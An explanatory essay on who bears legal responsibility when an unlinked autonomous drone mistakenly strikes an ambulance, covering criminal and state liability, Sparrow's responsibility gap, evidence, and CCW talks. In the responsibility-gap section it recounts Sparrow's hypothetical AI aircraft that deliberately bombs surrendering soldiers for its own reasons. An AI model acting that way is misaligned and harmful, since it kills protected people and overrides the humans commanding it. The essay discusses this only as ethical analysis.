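Suppose one of ten unconnected drones, searching a road for military trucks, dives at a civilian ambulance and kills the driver, a paramedic and a patient. The ambulance has a red cross on each side, but the drone approaches from above, and its targeting rule matches the plain, box-shaped body to the target profile. Nobody meant to hit an ambulance. An operator loaded the settings and launched the drone, a commander ordered the mission, developers at a private company wrote the rule, an official approved the weapon, and a state sent the army that used it.

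These five are not all held responsible under the same rules. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes state responsibility from individual criminal responsibility. A state is responsible for any breach of its international obligations by people acting for it, while individuals are criminally responsible only for serious violations that count as war crimes. A state can therefore owe compensation for the ambulance even if nobody has committed a crime. To convict a person, a prosecutor must prove a prohibited act, a guilty state of mind and a recognised form of involvement, such as committing the crime or helping someone else to commit it.

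### What did the commander know?

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or against medical vehicles that display the protective emblem. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who programs drones to attack ambulances meets that standard. So does a commander who launches drones while practically certain that the drones will hit an ambulance, even if the commander regrets it.

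Whether a commander is practically certain that the drones will mistake an ambulance for a military truck can depend on how many ambulances they will encounter. Suppose tests have shown that the software makes this mistake with 10% of ambulances, and that it assesses each ambulance once. A commander who expects two ambulances in the search area faces a 19% chance of at least one mistake. A commander who expects 40, because the road leads to a busy hospital, faces a chance of about 98.5%. The first commander has taken a risk, but only the second knows that a mistake is almost certain.

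The same 40 ambulances might instead be spread over 20 missions with 20 different commanders. Each commander then faces a 19% chance of at least one mistake, but the headquarters that ordered the missions can expect about four mistakes across all of them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. If so, a prosecutor might struggle to use what headquarters knew about the missions as a whole.

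The main legal dispute is about recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it without justification. Additional Protocol I requires a person to have acted "wilfully". The Red Cross commentary interprets this to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and international tribunals have agreed. Article 30 of the Rome Statute does not mention recklessness, and according to Bo and colleagues, many scholars conclude that the article generally excludes it. Some lawyers argue that the statute may still cover *dolus eventualis*, a related idea from continental European law in which a person foresees that a result is likely and accepts it.

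| What the commander knew | Mental state | War crime under Additional Protocol I? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the drone to attack ambulances | Direct intent | Yes | Yes |
| Was practically certain it would hit one | Indirect intent | Yes | Yes |
| Knew of a serious risk and took it without justification | Recklessness | Probably | Probably not, but disputed |
| Should have found out about the risk but didn't | Negligence | No | No |
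| Could not have foreseen it | None | No | No |

The commander who knew about the 19% risk and launched without a good reason could therefore be guilty under one treaty but not the other. National law may also differ, since some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat negligence as a disciplinary matter.

A commander who never reads the test report may be safer from prosecution than one who does. Failing to take precautions breaches the law of armed conflict but is not in itself a war crime. A prosecutor can still use the failure as evidence of intent. For example, a commander who ignores a warning in the weapon's manual against using it near hospitals will find it harder to claim ignorance.

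### The operator, and the trouble with Article 28

The operator's position depends mostly on what happened before launch. Bo and colleagues point out that users may generally assume that earlier decision-makers acted in good faith, because nobody can check every part of a complex weapon. An operator who followed the manual and an apparently lawful order has a strong defence, but one who widened the search area to include the hospital road does not.

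Lawyers also disagree about whether failing to stop an unlawful attack can itself be a war crime. The states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about failures to act. The question matters a lot for a drone that a person can recall, but the operator of an unlinked drone has no way to intervene.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute may offer a way to prosecute the commander. It makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Proving that a commander should have known about a crime is much easier than proving that they intended it.

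But the article applies to human subordinates. A drone can't form the intent that makes an act a crime, and the court tries only people. If the operator didn't have that intent either, nobody under the commander has committed a crime that the commander could have prevented.

Some lawyers think a commander's relationship to an autonomous weapon is enough like their relationship to a soldier for command responsibility to apply. Even then, an unlinked drone would not meet one proposed test of effective control, reported by Bo and colleagues, which requires constant real-time monitoring and the ability to abort the mission. Article 28 remains useful if an operator knowingly sends drones to attack ambulances and a commander who should have known about it does nothing.

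### The developers and the reviewing official

The developers may have made the decisive mistake, perhaps by training the classifier on hundreds of military trucks and no ambulances. The most plausible charge against them under the Rome Statute would be assisting a war crime (Article 25(3)(c)). This covers people who provide the means for a crime, even from far outside the battlefield.

A charge of aiding and abetting requires the developers to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a developer who forgot about ambulances had no such purpose. There must also be a crime to assist. If neither the operator nor the commander acted with guilty intent, the case against the developers lacks an underlying crime, as does the case under Article 28.

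Holding developers responsible is also difficult in practice. Several teams may have written the software for different purposes, and if they finished before the war began, it is harder to show the required connection to the conflict. A developer who updates target profiles for an army during the fighting is much more exposed to liability, especially if the update is meant to let the drones attack protected vehicles.

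The official who approved the drone may have been careless without committing a war crime. The duty to review new weapons belongs to the state, and Bo and colleagues note that few, if any, internationally agreed standards exist for how to do so. An official who never asked about ambulances might face discipline at most. One who hid a bad test result would be far more blameworthy, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the official hid it to help a crime.

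A careful review also affects the case against everyone else. If the official approved the drone only for open country and the manual said so, a commander who sent it down a hospital road would have broken a written limit. That is better evidence of what the commander knew than an investigator could usually get from the software.

### What the state owes

The state is the easiest party to connect with the strike. A state acts through people, so lawyers attribute the operator's and commander's conduct to it, even if the operator or commander exceeded orders. This doesn't require treating the drone's conduct as anyone's act. The developers' conduct counts as the state's only if they worked on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopted their conduct as its own. If none of these applies, the state is still responsible for its own failures, such as buying the drone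 without an adequate review.

A claimant also has to show that the state broke a rule. Bo and colleagues describe an unresolved disagreement about when, if ever, an attack that hits civilians by honest mistake breaches the law. A state might argue that the commander did everything feasible and that nobody could have expected an ambulance on that road. If nobody had tested the software on ambulances, the claimant would have a strong case that the state failed to take feasible precautions, because that claim depends on the care taken and doesn't require proof of a guilty mind.

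A state responsible for a breach must make full reparation, which can mean restoring what can be restored, paying compensation, and formally acknowledging the wrong. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict liable for compensation "if the case demands". The paramedic's family usually can't bring an international claim and depends on their government to do it. Some armies make *ex gratia* payments to victims without admitting legal fault.

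In 2016 the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes even though no person had acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposed holding states accountable for these serious violations of the law of armed conflict through "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation. One option is strict liability. If a state's drone hit an ambulance, a victim's family would need to prove that the drone hit it, but not that anyone had been careless.

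Ordinary civil law offers some support. Blycha and colleagues note that negligence requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not exactly how it will happen. A machine's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and doesn't excuse the harm. Anyone can foresee that a drone searching for trucks may hit the wrong one, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted that this ambulance's roof would cause the classifier to misidentify it. They say it is still an open question whether strict liability should fall on whoever deploys a swarm.

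Compensation would help the family and give the army a financial reason to test how its drones respond to ambulances. But a wealthy state might treat the payments as a routine expense, and few international courts could order it to pay without its consent. War torts would also be a poor substitute for prosecution when someone acted recklessly, because a payment from the treasury does not single out a commander who ignored a warning.

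### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the difficulty is deeper than the wording of the treaties. His argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) has roughly these steps:

1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers and commander neither control nor can reliably predict.
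3. It is unfair to hold the programmers or the commander responsible for those choices.
4. The machine can't be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody can therefore fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes, so using it is unethical.

Sparrow supports the first step by appealing to respect for the enemy. If nobody will answer for a decision to kill people, he says, their killers have treated them like vermin. He adds that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

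For the second and third steps, he imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It does this for reasons of its own, such as to avoid having to guard prisoners, and not because of a targeting error. Blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and blaming the commander would mean punishing someone for the machine's choice.

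The fourth step depends on the claim that punishment must make the offender suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. In the ambulance case, the drone blew itself up, so there is no machine left to punish.

By Sparrow's own account, however, the argument fails at its second step for a simple drone, because a drone that follows a fixed rule has no purposes of its own. He writes that weapons that merely act without immediate human control raise no ethical questions that other modern long-range weapons don't. When a shell lands in the wrong place, the officer who ordered the shot remains responsible, because the officer accepted that risk. A neural network that mistakes an ambulance for a truck is harder to understand, but it has still made an error rather than chosen to kill a paramedic.

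One part of his argument fits the ambulance better. He says that when soldiers use anti-personnel mines, no one takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. The drone's crew likewise let that depend on which vehicles came by.

The simplest reply to Sparrow is that anyone who launches a weapon knowing it is unpredictable is responsible for what it does. In the ambulance case, this reply fits a commander who knew about the hospital and the 10% error rate. It fits much less well if the manufacturer had falsely assured the commander that the software never mistakes ambulances for trucks, because most of the blame then belongs to whoever gave that assurance. The reply also covers only responsibility for taking a risk, which deserves less blame than killing a paramedic on purpose and may not be enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute.

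Several people can also share responsibility. Bo (2025) develops this view in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller. Heller points out that the law already treats a soldier's honest mistake as a non-criminal accident, so a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one with human soldiers. Bo agrees that a gap already exists but doesn't think anyone should accept it as inevitable. She argues that targeting mistakes are likely to come from a chain of linked errors by people and machines, and that the rules on responsibility should account for the whole chain.

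In the ambulance case, the developers might have left ambulances out of the training images, a tester might have noted the omission in an appendix, the reviewing official might have missed the note, and the planner might have failed to check for hospitals. Any of them could have prevented the strike. Sharing responsibility among them describes this failure more accurately than blaming one person does, and it would help an army that wanted to prevent another such strike. But the result can be that four people are each modestly at fault and none has committed a crime. Two people can also each be fully responsible for the same strike, as the operator and the commander might be if both knew that the road was full of ambulances.

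A third reply is to assign responsibility before launch. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees to answer for whatever the machines do. A general might sign such an agreement for the ten drones. The paramedic's family would then know whom to hold to account, and the general might have to resign. Sparrow's complaint about unfairness would be somewhat weaker because the general volunteered.

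But no court should convict the general of a war crime on the signature alone. Devitt, who also wants people to accept responsibility in advance, says that moral responsibility requires knowledge and the ability to foresee the consequences. A general who signs without understanding the classifier has neither, and would also fail the tracing condition described earlier. The agreement would be much more useful if it listed the drone's known faults, including the 10% error rate, because the signature would then be evidence that the general knew about them.

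For a drone with a fixed rule, the responsibility gap is mostly in criminal law. Someone will usually deserve some blame for the strike on the ambulance, but often that blame will be too little, or of the wrong kind, to support a war crimes conviction. Sparrow's stronger claim, that nobody could fairly be blamed, could hold only for a machine much more like a person than this drone.

### Where the swarm's design puts the decision

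Burak Oktenli, writing for the Lieber Institute in July 2026, argues that responsibility in a swarm also depends on the rule that combines the members' readings into an action. He describes three patterns he sees in Ukraine.

In his first pattern, a small group attacks only when each member's own attack threshold has been met. He thinks responsibility is fairly easy to trace here, because people explicitly confirm the steps and someone records the confirmations. His second pattern is a large operation that succeeds if enough drones get through, whatever happens to any one of them. Responsibility is spread across the whole operation, and investigators cannot tell from any single drone's behaviour whether the attack was lawful. In the third pattern, one drone leads and the others follow. The decision is then easy to locate, but an enemy who misleads the leader also misleads the followers, and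 investigators have to ask whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do.

The ten unconnected drones do not combine anything, so they don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They most resemble the first pattern, because each drone acts on its own threshold. But the first pattern is traceable because it includes human confirmations, which the ten drones lack. One drone's reading also cannot overrule another's.

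The drones' independence makes one part of an investigation easier. The only machine cause of each strike is one drone's reading of one scene, so investigators do not have to reconstruct a vote or a chain of messages between drones to explain why one dived at an ambulance.

If three drones hit three ambulances, though, a single choice by the developers may have caused all three strikes. Such a common-cause error makes the group resemble Oktenli's third pattern, with the shared software in place of the leader. Three separate inquiries might each report an unlucky accident. A single inquiry into all three strikes would be much more likely to find the missing training images, and would focus more on the developers and the reviewing official than on the operator.

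The first strike on an ambulance may have been a surprise, but once the army learns of it, it knows that every copy of the software may share the flaw and make the same mistake. A commander who hears about the strike and launches ten more copies the next morning, on the same road and with the same settings, can no longer call a second such strike unforeseeable and is at least close to reckless. The commander can be held responsible on this basis only if someone investigates the first strike and passes on the result, and an army that prefers not to know can avoid doing so.

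### Proving what happened

These judgments all depend on evidence, and the ten drones leave very little. A drone that explodes on impact usually destroys its memory. Because it had no link, it sent the crew no pictures or log beforehand. The crew may not know which of the ten hit the ambulance.

Some governments expect autonomous weapons to make investigations easier. Bo and colleagues quote a British statement that accountability "might even be improved" by automatic recording. That is plausible for a weapon that returns to base or transmits its log. A one-way drone would need a recorder that could survive the explosion. Someone would also have to recover it, possibly from enemy territory.

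Oktenli writes that a good log can show whether the sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its conclusion, and whether it wavered before acting. It can't show that what the system sensed was true. The log of the ambulance strike might read "military truck, 94%" whether dirt had hidden a marking on the roof, the training images had been inadequate, or an enemy had tampered with the camera's input. Oktenli is especially concerned that an enemy could distort a swarm's picture of its surroundings slowly over weeks, leaving records that are consistent with each other but wrong.

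An army can keep a good deal of evidence on the ground, however, if it decides to do so before launch.

| Evidence | What it could show about the ambulance | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Launch settings and the order | The area, time limit and target profile, and who approved them | Whether the drone obeyed them |
| Software version and an unused drone that runs it | Whether the rule tends to misread ambulances | What this drone's camera picked up |
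| Test results and weapons review | Whether anyone had tested for this mistake or warned about it | Whether the commander read the warning |
| Images and reports available to the crew | Whether the crew should have expected ambulances | What changed after launch |
| Wreckage | The type of drone, perhaps its serial number or some code | What the commander knew |

The unused drone may be the most valuable evidence, because investigators can fly it over a similar ambulance. If it misreads the vehicle on 45 of 50 passes, a simple test would have revealed the problem, and the developers and reviewers will struggle to explain why nobody ran one. If it misreads the vehicle only once in 50 passes, the commander's claim of bad luck becomes more believable. This test works only if the army has preserved the exact software version that flew, since a later update may have removed the fault.

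The evidence is also likely to be split between enemies. The side that suffered the strike may hold the wreckage, while the side that launched the drone holds the settings, test results and orders. Bo and colleagues note that outside investigators usually depend on a state being willing to share such records, and that states have wide discretion over how they investigate themselves. They recommend more routine administrative inquiries, which can reveal poor testing or a missing warning even when there is no war crime to prosecute.

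Investigators of the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians, could read software from the Russian drone, but the software doesn't show what the people who launched it intended. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators selected a category of target, not a victim, and he thinks a commander is unlikely to face prosecution for unforeseeable deaths that nobody was watching. His article of November 2026 describes the forensic findings but mentions no charges. A prosecutor might have a better chance by starting with the decision to attack a petrol station. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is itself a war crime, so unless the station was a military objective, the prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone meant to kill those three people.

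Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon that prevents a state from tracing conduct back to people would probably be incompatible with the law, and that states should not deploy it. Lacking a radio wouldn't by itself put the ten drones in that category, because people made most of their decisions before launch, when the army could have recorded them. An army that kept no settings, test results or copy of the software would have much more trouble defending its choice.

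## What rules exist or are proposed for weapons that cannot be recalled?

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, but since at least 1907 states have had rules for devices that go on acting after their users lose control of them. The drafters had mines and bomblets in mind, so these rules seldom bind drone crews. They are still useful precedents because they set numerical limits on matters that the general law of targeting leaves to a commander's judgement, such as how long a weapon may stay dangerous and how often its safety devices may fail.

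### Mines and submunitions

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers naval mines that explode on contact. A navy may lay unanchored mines only if they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

Control over a drone without an operator link ends at launch, so a similar rule would require it to become harmless within one hour of take-off. Ten drones that stop searching after 40 minutes would do so within the time limit, but any that landed in a field with a live warhead would still be dangerous and would not comply. The rule on moorings suggests that a drone should also disarm itself when it detects that it has left its area or can no longer determine its position.

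In an hour, a mine in a 2-knot current drifts less than 4 kilometres, while a drone flying at 60 kilometres per hour could be 60 kilometres away. A rule for drones would therefore need to limit area as well as time.

Amended Protocol II, the 1996 treaty on mines, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its strictest numerical limits apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for instance when a battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail at most 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001).

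If ten drones only just met these standards, there would be a 65% chance that at least one failed to destroy itself on time, but only about a 1% chance that any still worked at the later deadline. Both deadlines are far too long for a weapon that does its damage in half an hour. The requirement for two mechanisms is a more useful precedent, as long as a single error can't disable both.

The protocol requires such mechanisms on scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible". Anti-personnel mines that soldiers place without these mechanisms must lie inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. The equivalent for drones would be to fly them only over guarded ground closed to civilians. An army might be able to arrange that on its own side of the front, but is unlikely to on the enemy's side.

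The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface and designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A drone in flight does not meet this definition, but one that lands beside a road and waits for a truck fits it fairly well.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts a munition that meets all five of these conditions:

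- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The American CBU-97, with ten submunitions, fails the first condition. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which carries two, qualifies for the exemption.

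Ten quadcopters that take off from the ground are outside this treaty because no munition releases them. A missile that released ten armed drones of 5 kilograms each would arguably be a cluster munition, because the exemption covers only munitions with fewer than ten submunitions. A missile with nine such drones could be exempt if they met the other conditions. The limit applies to each munition, so an army could fire a second missile with nine more. The exemption doesn't require the "single target object" to be military, because the general rules on targeting cover that. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined the treaty.

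### What the Geneva experts agreed

The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists two late versions of the group's working draft (18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026) and two draft reports (7 July and 3 September 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

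The December draft of the elements, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins by describing the weapons it covers. It stays close to the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, but describes a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and other components. A weapon still counts if a person has set the target parameters beforehand, so the description would cover the ten drones.

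Hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that whether a system fits the final description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On his reading, a system that chooses which members of a class to attack fits the description. He distinguished this from an attack on a specific group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation.

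On this reading, drones that hunt for any military truck in an area are autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether the same drones count when a crew sends them against one convoy that a scout has found. The crew has picked out the group, which suggests they don't, but the drones could still hunt any truck.

The December draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but left open whether the context could ever justify control that ends at launch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that this question came up in earlier talks, as whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

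By the final week, the chair was proposing "control and human judgment" instead. In the United Nations' transcript of that week's debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel preferred the new word order because it thought the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the system throughout its operation. Israel said people may also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the system.

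One proposal in that debate would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the system, which would have made an unlinked drone very hard to justify. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a person may have only seconds to react. That argument is good for air defence but much weaker for drones that search for half an hour, because a person with a working link would have time to stop them.

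The ICRC took a position between these two. It said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but people must control its effects in the particular attack. Italy later described the agreed version as control and judgement exercised "directly or indirectly". Under that wording, choosing the area, the time limit and the moment of launch can probably count as control over a drone that nobody can contact.

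At a preparatory meeting the following week, delegations described what the final elements had gained and lost. The meeting's transcript is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final elements, as delegations described them |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", direct or indirect |
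| Unpredictable effects | No use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Ban not retained (Brazil, ICRC) |
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word appears, but users must be able to anticipate effects adequately | Neither included, though both were in the June draft (Ireland) |
| Traceability | Not mentioned | Not included, though it was in the June draft (Ireland) |
| Time, area and scale | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | A baseline of control measures (Brazil), but no specific operational guidance (ICRC) |
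| Changes to the mission by the software | No significant change without human intervention | Requirement for human authorisation not carried forward (Norway) |
| Legal review after modification | Required if the change significantly affects targeting or effects | Not retained (Ireland) |

Brazil told the meeting that every earlier version of the working draft had included reliability, predictability and traceability. The December version contains none of those words. The June version has all three, and the ICRC noted in August that the July draft required them, along with explainability. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, Armenia thanked the chair for keeping safeguards on reliability. The deletion therefore seems to have come in the last day and a half.

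A traceability requirement could have obliged an army to keep the settings, orders and software for the ten drones, which leave few records of their own.

The limit on the number of engagements had disappeared from the text by the final week, and the ICRC joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking for its return. The December wording could have restricted a networked swarm more than a group of drones that don't communicate. A networked swarm of ten drones might count as one "functionally integrated" system, so a limit of three engagements would stop the whole swarm after its third strike. Ten unconnected drones look more like ten systems. If each could strike only once, all ten could strike without any exceeding the limit.

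Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the final report as "significantly watered down" and says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. It adds that the group removed references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

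The charge of dilution is largely fair, but not every deletion was meant to weaken the rules. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. The December draft also stated that nothing in it had reached consensus until everything had, so there had never been consensus on the deleted clauses.

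For an unlinked group, the most serious loss is probably the ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The existing ban on indiscriminate attacks still prohibits much of the same conduct, but a specific rule would have made it harder for a state to claim that autonomous weapons were different.

Türkiye read even the remaining text narrowly. In its statement before the adoption, it said that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to duties each state already has. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and said that the references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On Türkiye's reading, a state could accept the elements and still use drones without a link if it already considered that use lawful.

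### The Review Conference

The experts could only recommend a next step. The decision belonged to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years and took place in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

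A majority of the CCW's parties were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 in August, and by September Human Rights Watch put the number at 70, or about 55% of the 128 parties. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block a mandate that most want.

Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States called the experts' agreement a significant accomplishment and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. It suggested a mandate of several years, with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

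NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays Associated Press reporting, says that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

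The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. A News reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, and that the result could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that states had not given an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It urged them to answer a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

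The new mandate requires the group to produce an instrument, which goes further than another round of general discussion. The mandate doesn't restrict any weapon in the meantime, and the states that opposed binding rules can still withhold consensus at the end.

Supporters could take the negotiations elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the cluster munitions convention. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. Singapore argued at the preparatory meeting that a premature treaty without the states that develop and operate autonomous weapons would have little effect. South Africa warned that using several forums could deepen divisions. If states wait, however, more armies may come to depend on these weapons before any rule exists.

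### How the main proposals would apply

The main proposals concern what a weapon attacks, whether people can foresee its effects, and whether someone can stop it. None would require the units in a group to exchange messages. The table applies the proposals to groups whose members don't communicate. "Supervision" here means that a person must be able to intervene throughout the attack.

| Group | Ban on unpredictable weapons | Ban on targeting people | Only military objectives by nature | Required supervision |
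|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moored torpedoes that respond to one class of submarine | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Unlinked drones that seek tanks in open country | Probably permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Unlinked drones that seek trucks near a town | Unclear | Permitted | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Unlinked drones that seek soldiers in a town | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
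| Unlinked drones that follow each other by sight | Unclear | Depends on the target profile | Depends on the target profile | Forbidden |
| Drones that seek tanks while an operator can stop each one | Probably permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. What this ban would cover depends on what users must be able to predict. The crew of the ten drones can predict the outer limits of the attack, such as its area and the number of strikes, but not which trucks the drones will hit. If knowing those limits is enough, the ban would permit the attack near the town. It probably wouldn't if users must be confident that every possible strike is lawful, which the ICRC argues existing law already requires. The same question arises for drones that follow each other by sight, since losing sight of one may change which targets the others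 attack.

This ban would be hard to enforce because, without an agreed measure of predictability, the state that built a weapon would usually decide whether the ban applied to it. Two armies could test the same drone and reach opposite conclusions. The ban would still be useful against the clearest cases, such as software that changes its own target profile in flight.

A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply. The ICRC's proposed wording covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted phrase also appears in the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, so the proposal treats a drone that targets soldiers much like such a mine. The ban would forbid the reported Bakhmut test if the drones' software was searching for soldiers, but it would permit drones that target trucks,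 even though their strikes would kill the drivers.

Machine learning makes the boundary less certain. If most of the military trucks in a classifier's training images had soldiers standing beside them, the classifier might respond partly to the soldiers. The drone might then dive at a group of people, even if its designers could honestly describe it as a weapon against vehicles.

Armies have a serious objection to this ban, because soldiers who are still fighting are lawful targets. The ban would protect them from autonomous drones even in a trench many kilometres from any civilian, but not from mortars, which can't recognise surrender either. The ICRC openly proposes going beyond existing law, citing the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers and the risk that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire the same weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer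 robots’?* (2026) reports a similar warning from the UN human rights office about armed groups and criminal organisations. Whether those dangers justify giving up some lawful attacks is a policy choice.

The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The December draft had a vaguer limit to "military objects". The ICRC's stricter limit would have forbidden Russia to send an autonomous drone to find an aim point at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, because a petrol station can become a military objective only through its use, purpose or location. All the ICRC's examples are objects, so it is unclear how the limit would apply to soldiers, though the ICRC's other proposal covers them.

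Trucks are a harder case. A truck built for an army is a military objective by nature, but a delivery van carrying ammunition is one only because of its use. A drone whose target profile matches both would break the limit.

This limit restricts what people may tell a weapon to attack, but its main weakness is that it can't prevent recognition errors. It works best for targets with no close civilian equivalent, such as submarines and air-defence radars, and least well for ordinary vehicles.

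Requiring human supervision would have the broadest effect on unlinked weapons. At the preparatory meeting, Maat for Peace, a civil-society group, said that people must remain able to intervene immediately and disable a system. Such a rule would forbid every unlinked group in the table, including torpedoes in an empty sea. Drones that don't message each other could still comply if each had its own link to an operator.

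The December draft had a much weaker version, which called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "or", a drone with no radio could comply with a timer alone, even if nobody could call off the attack when a school bus appeared.

The strongest objection to full supervision is that if drones must stop when they lose their link, an enemy can defeat the whole group by jamming it. If they may continue, supervision stops protecting people once the operator can no longer see what is happening. States could compromise by letting drones continue only against targets that a person had already selected, as the Pentagon's 2012 rule did for semi-autonomous weapons. A drone could then finish an attack on a selected tank but not search a town for a new one. This compromise would give up the most military advantage in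 open country, where an unlinked search for tanks endangers few civilians.
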